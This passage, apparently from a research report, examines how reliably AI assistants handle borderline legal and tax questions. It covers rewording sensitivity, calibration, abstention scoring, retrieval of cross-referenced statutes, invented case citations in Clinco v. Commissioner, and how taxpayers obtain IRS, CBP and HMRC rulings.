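| Llama 3B | 53 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 131 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 0 | 0.01 |

Most people thought 84 of the claims were covered. Llama 8B rejected every claim, and Llama 1B accepted every claim. Changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted Llama 70B's share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

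Requiring the same verdict from all nine wordings is a severe test. One version asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered, which would confuse many people. Even when the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five produced a unanimous verdict only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than the table suggests, because at least eight of the nine wordings produced the same verdict on 68 claims.

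*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a fair test of rewording also has to measure how often verdicts change without rewording. The problem is smaller here because the researchers read the probabilities directly instead of relying on one randomly chosen answer.

A party with money at stake could keep rewording a question until the model gave the party's preferred answer. Purushothama and colleagues report that, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues obtained opposing conclusions by subtly editing Newsom's own two questions.

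These models are weak by current standards, and the researchers mostly chose lightly trained ones because Newsom's argument rested on the training text. They also describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), however, reports that legal models were sensitive to superficial formatting, and that larger models were more sensitive.

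### Steady answers that differ from people's

Petersen and colleagues found that rewording a question no longer changed GPT-5's answers much, but those answers still matched people's poorly. Asking again or more carefully does not fix that kind of error.

In one of the 138 insurance claims, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did. Even after the researchers chose the yes/no cut-off that best fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on only 83% of claims. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority on 61%.

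Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many weeks a building project may overrun. Each model answered each question 20 times. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers were also more favourable to government and companies, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers call these findings initial. None of the questions concerned tax, but a lean towards government would matter in an assistant that had to weigh HMRC's arguments against a seller's.

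### How to read ten answers

Suppose a shop asks an assistant ten times, in identical words, whether a new snack is zero-rated. The results below are invented.

| Zero-rated / standard-rated | A fair reading | A mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | With this wording, the assistant usually answers "zero-rated" | The snack is certainly zero-rated |
| 7 / 3 | The assistant's answer depends partly on chance | A tribunal would zero-rate the snack with 70% probability |
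| 5 / 5 | One answer from this assistant is no guide | The legal arguments are evenly balanced |

Ten answers are too few to measure precisely how often the assistant gives each answer. If it answers "zero-rated" 80% of the time in the long run, about one in nine sets of ten answers will be unanimously "zero-rated". A 7–3 split is compatible with a long-run rate of about 35% to 93% for the more common answer, at the conventional 95% confidence level.

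With more repetitions, the shop could narrow that range but would learn nothing more about the law. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions. Their figures imply that between 48% and 59% of those unanimous answers matched the court's decision. A low score is unsurprising on cases that split the judges, but a user who treated 20 identical answers as certainty would often have been wrong. Unanimous answers were more reliable on Zhang and colleagues' contract questions. On a further 93 contracts, when one of the three models in their table gave the same answer 12 times, it was right 86% to 92% of the time.

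To turn a split into a probability, someone would need to collect many past questions on which the same assistant split 7–3 and count how often the majority answer was right. If it was right in 60 cases out of 100, a 7–3 split would mean about a 60% chance that the majority answer is right. It would take a separate test to show whether the confidence an assistant states in words is any better. Even without a record of past questions, the shop can read the three dissenting answers, which may contain the argument HMRC would make.

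### The case for using models anyway

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) respond to the sceptics that the alternative, human judgment, varies too. They reanalysed an experiment in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi gave models 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 3% of the rewordings in two disputes and on 2% to 9% in a third, and was close to a coin toss in the other two. They conclude that people can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to distrust it. That is a fair point about rewording, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that inconsistency often reflects the model more than the difficulty of the question.

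Arbel and Hoffman also compare models with individuals. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average view. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9. This comparison makes the models look better than a comparison with a survey would, because surveying 100 people averages out individual quirks, whereas asking one model 100 times repeats the same quirk.

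*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) raises the deeper objection that no experiment can prove a model's interpretation correct, because there is no independent record of a legal text's meaning to check it against. Arbel and Hoffman responded by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking readers to predict it, so that the hidden term served as the record. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' score fell to about 60%, still higher than that of every human group. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) adds that models also resemble lay people in judging carelessness more by what others usually do than by what is economically efficient.

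The hidden-term experiment is good evidence that a model can use the rest of a contract to infer what the two parties wanted. It is weak evidence that a model can classify a borderline snack, because the contracts originally contained the hidden term, whereas Parliament never specified how to classify giant marshmallows. The products that reach a tribunal also tend to be unusual, and the models did worst on unusual cases.

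### Whose agreement counts

A model could match the public's understanding of words perfectly and still misapply a tax statute. Under Note 5, a cereal bar can be confectionery whether or not shoppers would call it that, and the tribunal in the Nutella case set aside Ferrero's survey. Courts and the public can also differ about ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues discuss work by Eric Martínez, who found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 78% of questions from real disputes. He concluded that GPT-4 matched lay opinion at least as well as the courts had.

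Agreement with judges is also an imperfect measure, because judges disagree with one another. Posner and Saran took their car accident case from an earlier experiment on 61 US federal judges, who gave the legally expected answer only 52% of the time. Kansas law would have cut the injured passenger's award from $750,000 to $250,000, and the judges seemed reluctant to apply it. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran caution that the unexpected answers were not necessarily mistakes. In half of the versions, the judge had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" with the dispute, and that test leaves some discretion.

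In one of those versions, GPT-5 chose Kansas law in all 25 runs, but only about 18% of the small group of judges who received that version chose Kansas law. A litigant who used those 25 identical answers to predict the court's decision would probably have been wrong.

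## Experiments on confidence and declining to answer

An assistant that gives the same answer every time can still warn the user that the answer is doubtful, either by stating low confidence or by declining to answer. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on questions with a known right answer.

### Two measures of stated confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far an assistant's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, for example ten bands of ten percentage points each, and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

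*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines the Brier score as the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each individual answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is a perfect score on both measures.

In this invented example, three assistants give the same five VAT classifications but state different confidence in them.

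| Classification | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 (right) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 (right) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 (wrong) | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 (wrong) | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.18 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Assistant A gave three answers at 90% confidence and got two right (67%), a gap of 23 points. It gave two answers at 60% confidence and got one right (50%), a gap of 10 points. Its expected calibration error is therefore 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18. Its squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.16, 0.81 and 0.36, which average 0.27.

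Assistant B has no calibration error, because it gives 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time. But its user cannot tell which answers need checking. Assistant C has the worst calibration error but is the most helpful of the three, since every answer it gave with 90% confidence was right. C has the best Brier score because the score also depends on how well an assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a better Brier score does not prove better calibration. Five answers are far too few to test either properly.

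### Good on average, bad on hard cases

An assistant can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on borderline questions. Suppose it answers 90 clear questions and 10 borderline ones, stating 90% confidence every time, and gets 85 of the clear questions and 5 of the borderline ones right. It is right on 90 of the 100 questions, so its expected calibration error is zero. On the borderline questions alone, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing between two VAT rates, and its calibration error is 0.40. The borderline figure is the relevant one for a seller who asks because her product is unusual.

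A milder version of this appeared in a test on real court decisions. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They tested it on 1,575 alleged violations, including 112 on which the judges had split. After a standard correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, the calibration error was 0.03 overall but 0.08 on the split decisions. The split decisions hardly affected the overall figure because they made up only 7% of the test.

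Xu and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities with the judges' votes. If six of seven judges find a violation, the vote share is 86%, so a model that gives a probability of 99% is 13 points off. The correction improved ordinary calibration but increased the average distance from the votes from 26 points to 37. A model's probabilities can therefore become a better guide to how often it is right but a worse guide to how far judges disagree. Training the model on the vote shares hardly helped. This was an older kind of model, so the sizes of these errors are little guide to those of current assistants, but calibration and distance from the votes can diverge for any model.

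### When the right authority is missing

When an assistant is asked about a product that no tribunal has considered, such as Mega Marshmallows in 2015, it should report that it found no decision on the point instead of citing the closest one. Demir (2026) tested a similar skill in *Commit or Abstain?*, using extracts from US court opinions. Each extract cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, the point of law that the court decided. The test hides the summary and offers five possible holdings.

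Demir added a sixth option, that none of the other five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The test covered six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows seven of the ten models.

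| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ordinary | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 85.6% | 2.1% |

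Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it also rejected the right holding about a quarter of the time. Apart from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ordinary models usually chose a holding whether or not a right one was among the options. Demir used mostly cheap ordinary models and ran them with little or no reasoning before the answer, so stronger models or more reasoning might produce better results.

In a pilot on 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence with each answer. It chose a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct holding, and its average confidence in those wrong choices was 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. A lawyer who checked only answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 would have missed many of the mistakes.

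The stated confidence was still somewhat informative. When Demir counted every answer with a confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, the number of wrong choices dropped considerably. But developers need questions with known answers to find such a cut-off, and few borderline tax cases have known answers.

A second model can also check the first. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions and declined to answer 3.0% even though the right holding was available. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, and needless referrals to a person rose to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is *k* times as harmful as a needless referral, the total harm is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair does less harm once *k* exceeds about 1.1. Demir knows of no study that has measured *k*, but a false authority in a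 tax appeal is surely more harmful than one extra look at a database.

### Scoring that makes declining worthwhile

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions.

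Let a right answer score +1, a wrong one −*c*, and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, the score for declining, when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *c* = 9 it is 90%.

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 50 of them and gets 45 right. On plain accuracy, the first wins 60 to 45. With a penalty of *c* = 3 per wrong answer, the first scores 60 − 120 = −60 and the second scores 45 − 15 = 30.

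The rule determines whether an assistant should answer. If the assistant declines and scores zero, the shop still has to price the snack, and the VAT rate it should charge depends on its own cost threshold. In a borderline case where nobody can justifiably be more than 60% sure, a test with *c* = 3 would also reward an assistant for withholding a 60% estimate that the shop could use. A fair scoring rule for such cases would have to give credit for well-calibrated probabilities, as the Brier score does.

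### Whether models follow the rule

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 versions of four small open models general-knowledge questions and instructed them to decline if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but their share fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

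Some of the decisions contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its estimate has changed. One version contradicted itself in this way on 40% of the questions, compared with an average of 13.5%. Moon also tried telling the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. The threshold still barely affected whether they answered.

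Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' own test, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

A developer can instead have a separate program decide whether to show the model's answer. The program estimates the chance that each answer is right, adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the estimate clears the threshold. In Moon's test, the program showed 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, a pattern consistent with the rule. But when Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by declining every question.

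Terven and colleagues ran into the same problem with a program they trained to pick out reliable answers. On the kind of questions used in training, it answered more than a simpler filter did (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second set of questions, it too scored below zero. A company that sets its threshold on everyday VAT questions therefore has little reason to trust that threshold on the unusual products that end up before a tribunal.

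### An extra option changes the answer

The format of a question can also lead a model to decline to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

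When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose these meaningless words almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Labelling the options A, B and C did not remove the effect either.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked again about the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, so the researchers concluded that many of the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer. This is only partly convincing, because random guessing gets 50% on true-or-false questions, and under a scoring rule with *c* = 3 a model that is 66% sure should decline. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on puzzles where it was the correct answer. The "Triangular" result is harder to defend, since the instructions didn't define that word.

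A question about VAT on a snack has two possible answers, like a true-or-false puzzle. If a developer lets an assistant choose between "zero-rated", "standard-rated" and "unclear", it may answer "unclear" for some products because that option is there. The developer can check by removing the option and measuring how often the assistant correctly classifies those products. The effect was weaker in the larger models of the one family that the researchers tested at several sizes.

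### A tax system that prices its mistakes

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) presents systems that calculate US income tax and hand some cases to a professional. The test set, SARA, contains nine sections of the US tax code and 100 invented cases in which the task is to calculate the tax owed.

In the simplest version, a language model reads the law and the facts and works out the tax itself. In the second, the model translates the law and the facts into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a separate solver runs it. If the program fails or takes more than ten seconds, the system declines to answer. A third version gives the model a handwritten Prolog translation of the law and five similar cases already translated, so it only has to translate the new facts. Any version can also run twice and decline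 unless both runs produce the same amount.

The researchers then put a price on each outcome:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct amount, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If it understates the tax by less than that, the cost is zero.
- If it declines, the cost is $270, the average amount that an American spends on filing a tax return.

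The break-even price is the average cost over all cases, which is the least a company could charge per return if it paid for its system's mistakes. For example, a system handles four returns. It overstates the tax on the first by $400, understates the tax on the second by $8,000 when the correct tax is $30,000, understates the tax on the third by $2,000, and declines the fourth. The costs are $400, $1,600, $0 and $270, so the break-even price is $567.50.

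| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $218.64 |
| o3 translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

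GPT-5 on its own got three-quarters of the cases right, but its break-even price of $299 was still higher than that of a system that declined every case. The price depends heavily on a few large errors, and the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is $288 either way. A system using Llama 3.3 declined 56 of the 100 cases and still had a break-even price of about $252,000, so declining often does not keep the price down if the remaining answers include an enormous mistake.

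The last two rows show that more caution can cost more. The second run had three fewer wrong answers but five more abstentions, and the abstentions added $13.50 to the price. That is the entire difference in price between the two rows, so the three errors apparently cost nothing under the formula, perhaps because they were small underpayments. A taxpayer would probably still count those as a cost, since she would owe the missing tax with interest and might have to deal with the IRS. The formula also assumes that using an AI system is not negligent in itself.

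### Catching contradictory facts

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, made flawed versions of 91 cases from the same test set. In 78 versions they removed a necessary figure, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 others they added a sentence that contradicted a stated fact, for example that a couple filed jointly when the case also said they filed separately. The correct response to every flawed version was to decline to answer.

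When a figure was missing, the six models almost never produced the original answer, though some gave an unsupported amount instead of declining. Contradictions were more dangerous because the four models that did best on undamaged cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory cases and returned the original amount without warning in 63% to 76% of them.

When the researchers then asked the same four models only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models spotted 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A system that ran this check alongside the calculation, and declined whenever it found a contradiction, lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy on undamaged cases. Comparing three runs of the calculation caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, which fits the earlier finding that a stable answer can be wrong.

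The check did not work for missing facts. It flagged something as missing in 80% of the undamaged cases, usually because the description left out details such as a person's age. An assistant that asked about every such detail would tire most users.

The models did worst on contradictions about dependants, the family members a taxpayer supports. They detected nearly every conflict between filing jointly and separately, but only 30% to 59% of the conflicts between having a child and having no dependants. These latter cases are the closest the experiment comes to a dispute over a category. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that both statements can be true, because a child counts as a dependant only after passing tests of age, residence and support, so some of the apparent misses may have been legally correct.

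### Why computed answers are different

In both tax experiments, every undamaged case has one correct amount, which a program can calculate. The test set's creators edited the law to remove ambiguity and wrote the facts to fit it. A system that declines to answer does so because of a weakness in the system or a defect in the facts, and a competent professional could calculate the amount once the facts were complete.

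A logic solver would not have settled the tax on Mega Marshmallows, because the doubtful step is translating the case into logic, which happens before the solver starts. A programmer could write a rule that sweetened prepared food is confectionery if people normally eat it with their fingers, but somebody would still have to enter whether eating a s'more counts as eating with the fingers. Once a language model had entered "no", the solver would return "zero-rated" every time, and two runs that made the same choice would agree.

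A solver can still help by making that step visible. An assistant could enter "yes" and then "no", and report that the classification depends on this one fact. It could also calculate the tax both ways to show the seller how much money is at stake. Neither experiment tested this use.

### Doubt in the model and doubt in the law

An assistant that is unsure how to classify Jaffa Cakes should become sure once it finds HMRC's list, but in late 2025 it should have stayed unsure about Mega Marshmallows however much it searched, because the law was unsettled.

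Computer scientists make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data would improve on a 50% forecast of heads. The distinction fits law imperfectly, because a later judgment can remove doubt that no earlier research could have removed.

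Outside law, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates sources of doubt by using three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third leaves out something essential, so the model should ask what the user means. All 16 confidence measures tested on five models became worse at identifying bad answers when the second or third kind of question was present. Questions with several acceptable answers made the models look too unsure, while unclear questions made them look too sure.

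The last result is worrying for tax advice, but those questions lacked details that the user could supply. No user can say where the legal boundary between a cake and a biscuit lies. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating ambiguity from the different interpretations of a question instead of from the model's answers. This method might work better for an ambiguous phrase like "made from the potato" than for a vague word like "cake".

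The closest legal study, by Xu and colleagues, treats a split vote among judges as doubt that lies in the case rather than in the model. The usual methods don't separate these two kinds of doubt, so the study measured how hard each case was for the model overall. Split decisions were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but among split decisions, difficulty had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07, which could easily be chance).

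No published study on tax questions appears to separate doubt caused by missing knowledge from doubt caused by unsettled law. A researcher could try to separate them by asking an assistant for its confidence twice, first with only the user's question and then with the full facts and every relevant authority. Any doubt that disappeared the second time would have come from missing knowledge. The researcher could also give the same facts and authorities to a group of tax lawyers. If the lawyers were evenly split but the assistant was 95% sure after seeing them, its confidence would not reflect a real dispute about the law.

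## Finding the ruling that governs, or seeing that none does

An assistant that is unsure how to classify a product should first find out whether a statute, decision or ruling already answers the question. The user needs that source or, if there is none, needs to know that and how to get a ruling of her own. The assistant can make mistakes here by missing a relevant source in its search or by making one up.

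### Following cross-references

Rules often use key terms that another provision defines. In the UK, the VAT on a warm sausage roll depends on a note about catering, a second note that defines "hot food", and a third that defines "hot". None of the three contains the words "sausage roll", so a search for those words could miss them all.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, studied this problem in South Korean fire-safety law, where an Act leaves details to a decree, the decree to a rule, and the rule to a technical standard. They collected 876 questions people had sent to the National Fire Agency, with officers' answers, and divided 131 statutes and regulations into 4,467 passages. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a classification that can make sprinklers compulsory. The fire decree defines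 a windowless storey but takes its definition of floor area from building law, so a search has to find passages from both.

A keyword search put 23% of the relevant passages in its top ten results. Two searches that compare meanings instead of words reached 49% and 54%. The researchers then added a step that passes part of the relevance score of each passage in the first results to the passages it cites, and discounts passages with links to almost everything. This raised the weaker meaning-based search to 53%, but the better one only to 55%. The best method left almost half of the relevant passages out of its top ten, and about a quarter out of its top fifty.

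### Answering with half the law

The second part of the study tested how a model responds when a necessary document is missing. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions. The researchers discarded questions that could be answered from the first provision alone, along with other faulty ones, and kept 3,395.

Each model answered under three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, the full-context prompt added both provisions, and the partial-context prompt added only the first. In the partial-context condition, the correct response was an option stating that the information was insufficient.

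| Model | Correct, zero-shot | Correct, partial context | Correct, full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% |

Qwen3-32B scored highest when it saw both provisions, but when one was missing, it failed to recognise the gap in 46% of the questions. GPT-4o failed in 28%. Further training on legal text made both Qwen models more accurate in the zero-shot and full-context conditions, but worse at recognising that a provision was missing. A company that trains an assistant on tax law should therefore test separately whether it recognises missing sources.

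Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, because in the partial-context condition the models probably sometimes gave the legally correct answer from memory. They were right 56% to 67% of the time with no documents. But a user could not tell correct answers from memory apart from wrong ones. The test was also lenient in one way, because the instructions told the models to choose the extra option if the evidence was insufficient, and few real users would add that. The models are now old, and the study did not measure how accurately commercial legal research tools cite their sources.

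In these questions the missing provision always existed. For a new snack there may be no decision to find, and a better search would not help. That situation is closer to Demir's questions with no correct holding, where most of the ordinary models usually chose a holding anyway. An assistant can rarely prove that no decision exists, but it can say which collections it searched, for which products, and up to what date. The user or her adviser can then check anything it did not search.

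### Cases that do not exist

The best-documented invented citations in US tax law come from a dispute over the late Peter Clinco's 2015 tax. The IRS had sent a notice of deficiency, the formal letter stating how much more tax it thinks someone owes. Clinco's lawyer argued that the notice was invalid because nobody had signed it in ink, and cited four cases in support. In *Clinco v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), Judge Mark Holmes concluded that a language model appeared to have invented three of them.

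| Cited case | What the brief claimed | What is really on the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| *Cacchillo* (2008) | Without a valid signature on the notice, the court cannot hear the case | Part of a case about relief from a spouse's tax debt |
| *Miller* (1971) | *Cacchillo* overturned this decision | Part of a case that never mentions a notice of deficiency |
| *Tefel* (2002) | Minor errors may be excusable, but a missing signature is not | Part of a case about a company's management fees |

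The IRS listed the suspect citations in its brief. Clinco's lawyer did not explain them in his reply and cited *Cacchillo* again. Holmes criticised him but imposed no sanction, and noted that it was not absolutely clear from the record that he had used AI.

US courts have long accepted unsigned notices, and Holmes traced the point back to before the Second World War, so the validity of the notice was not a borderline question. The invented cases made settled law look disputed. An assistant that sets out both sides of a question could do the same harm by inventing authority for one of them.

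In Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026), Holmes said he had seen fewer than a dozen such instances in the Tax Court. An IRS motion in another case, *Khoja*, also cited a case that does not exist. Somebody checked these citations because they were in court filings, but a shopkeeper who receives an invented case in a private conversation has no opponent to look it up.

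Four checks would have exposed the problem in *Clinco*:

1. Open the cited page. Volume 130 of the Tax Court's reports has a different case at page 132, where *Cacchillo* should be.
2. Match the name to the reference. A real *Miller v. Commissioner* exists, from 1984, so a search for the name alone might have seemed to confirm the citation.
3. Read what the case decided. The real *Miller* mentions only that the IRS sent a notice, and does not discuss what makes one valid.
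4. Search for decisions on the other side. Federal appeal courts held in 1992 and 1993 that an unsigned notice can be valid.

The Journal of Accountancy adds that some firms keep a log of the citations they have verified, or have a second person check them. An ordinary program with access to a case database could do the first two checks and remove any citation that fails before the user sees the answer. The other two require legal judgment, so a model may get them wrong.

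### Asking the agency for a ruling

If no existing source governs, the user may be able to get a ruling. In the United States, a taxpayer can ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on her own facts. Under the 2026 procedure, published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), she has to apply in writing before she files the return, state the facts completely, and list the authorities both for and against her. An assistant that has researched both sides of the argument has already gathered some of the material she needs.

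The IRS first contacts the applicant within 21 days. If it intends to rule against her, it tells her beforehand and lets her withdraw the request. She can ordinarily rely on a favourable ruling, but other taxpayers generally cannot. The IRS can revoke a ruling if it proves wrong or a change in the law makes it obsolete, but generally not retroactively unless the facts have materially changed.

The main obstacle to getting an IRS ruling is the price. *Annual revenue procedures exempt organizations*, by the accounting firm RSM, gives the 2026 fee as $43,700, with reduced fees of $3,450 and $9,775 for certain small organisations. The IRS also ordinarily declines to rule in some areas because the questions are too factual, as they often are in borderline cases. It does not rule on hypothetical situations, and it ordinarily does not rule on an issue already under audit or in court.

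A determination letter costs only $275, according to the fee schedule in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1*. But the IRS issues one only when clearly established rules already give the answer, so it is no use in a borderline case. Conversations with IRS staff do not bind the agency. The IRS does not reply to letters asking it to confirm what was said in them, and it warns that its silence is not confirmation.

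Customs agencies rule on how to classify goods that cross a border. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) will try to rule on any specifically described transaction if doing so is sound administration. Otherwise it sends general information or a refusal. In January 2021 CBP said it generally issued rulings within 30 days, or later if it needed a laboratory report. *How to request a CBP binding ruling*, a guide by the software vendor Tandom, puts the wait at 90 days or more for complex questions that go to headquarters. According to the guide, a ruling binds all CBP staff for the importer and transaction concerned until the agency changes or revokes it.

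US Customs and Border Protection's *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)* describes a database where the public can search these rulings. CROSS links a ruling to any later ruling that modified or revoked it. An assistant that uses the database has to follow those links, because the text of a revoked ruling may look valid.

British importers and exporters can apply online for the equivalent, an Advance Tariff Ruling. HMRC's *Apply for an Advance Tariff Ruling* gives a waiting time of 30 to 120 days and says only the holder named in the ruling can use it. The ruling is legally binding and generally lasts three years, according to another government page, *Binding tariff information rulings*. It decides the product's customs code, but not whether a snack is zero-rated. An assistant that searched for "HMRC ruling" and told a snack maker to apply for this one would have referred her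 to the wrong procedure.

A business can write to HMRC for a VAT ruling on its own product, often called a clearance. HMRC also runs a separate scheme, the *Advance Tax Certainty Service*. According to its staff manual, a clearance under this scheme binds HMRC for five years, but only if the customer's facts are true and no new statute, case law or accounting standard requires a different view. Under those terms, the Court of Appeal's 2025 ruling could have immediately ended a clearance for the marshmallow seller. An assistant should check that a user is eligible for the scheme before suggesting it.

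### The Morrisons chickens

A business may owe VAT even if it believes, after years of dealing with HMRC, that it already has a ruling. In the First-tier Tribunal's *WM Morrison Supermarkets Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), that belief was no defence to a VAT bill of £17,034,932.

Since October 2012, food that is hot when the customer gets it has been standard-rated for VAT if the seller has done any one of five things: heated it to be eaten hot, heated it to order, kept it hot, used packaging that retains heat or is specifically designed for hot food, or marketed it as hot. Morrisons, a supermarket chain, was selling roast chickens from heated cabinets for £4.40, and VAT would have raised the price to £5.28. It began putting some of the same chickens on unheated tables, where they cooled, and charged no VAT on them. In 2021 HMRC demanded the tax on these "cool-down" chickens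 for periods between 2017 and 2020.

The tribunal held that the chickens were hot food. Morrisons argued that HMRC had nevertheless approved selling them VAT-free. Morrisons staff had discussed the chickens with HMRC in 2012, and an HMRC officer who visited a store wrote in 2013 that the VAT treatment "appeared acceptable". In January 2014 he accepted the wording of some shop signs. In 2015 Morrisons mentioned its VAT-free chickens in a letter about other errors, and HMRC did not object.

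None of this amounted to a ruling. Morrisons could not produce a written request from 2012 or a record of what it had told the officer. In his 2014 letter, the officer stressed that he was dealing only with the signs, and that a product could be standard-rated under another of the tests. HMRC's failure to object in 2015 was not a ruling either, because Morrisons had not asked it a question.

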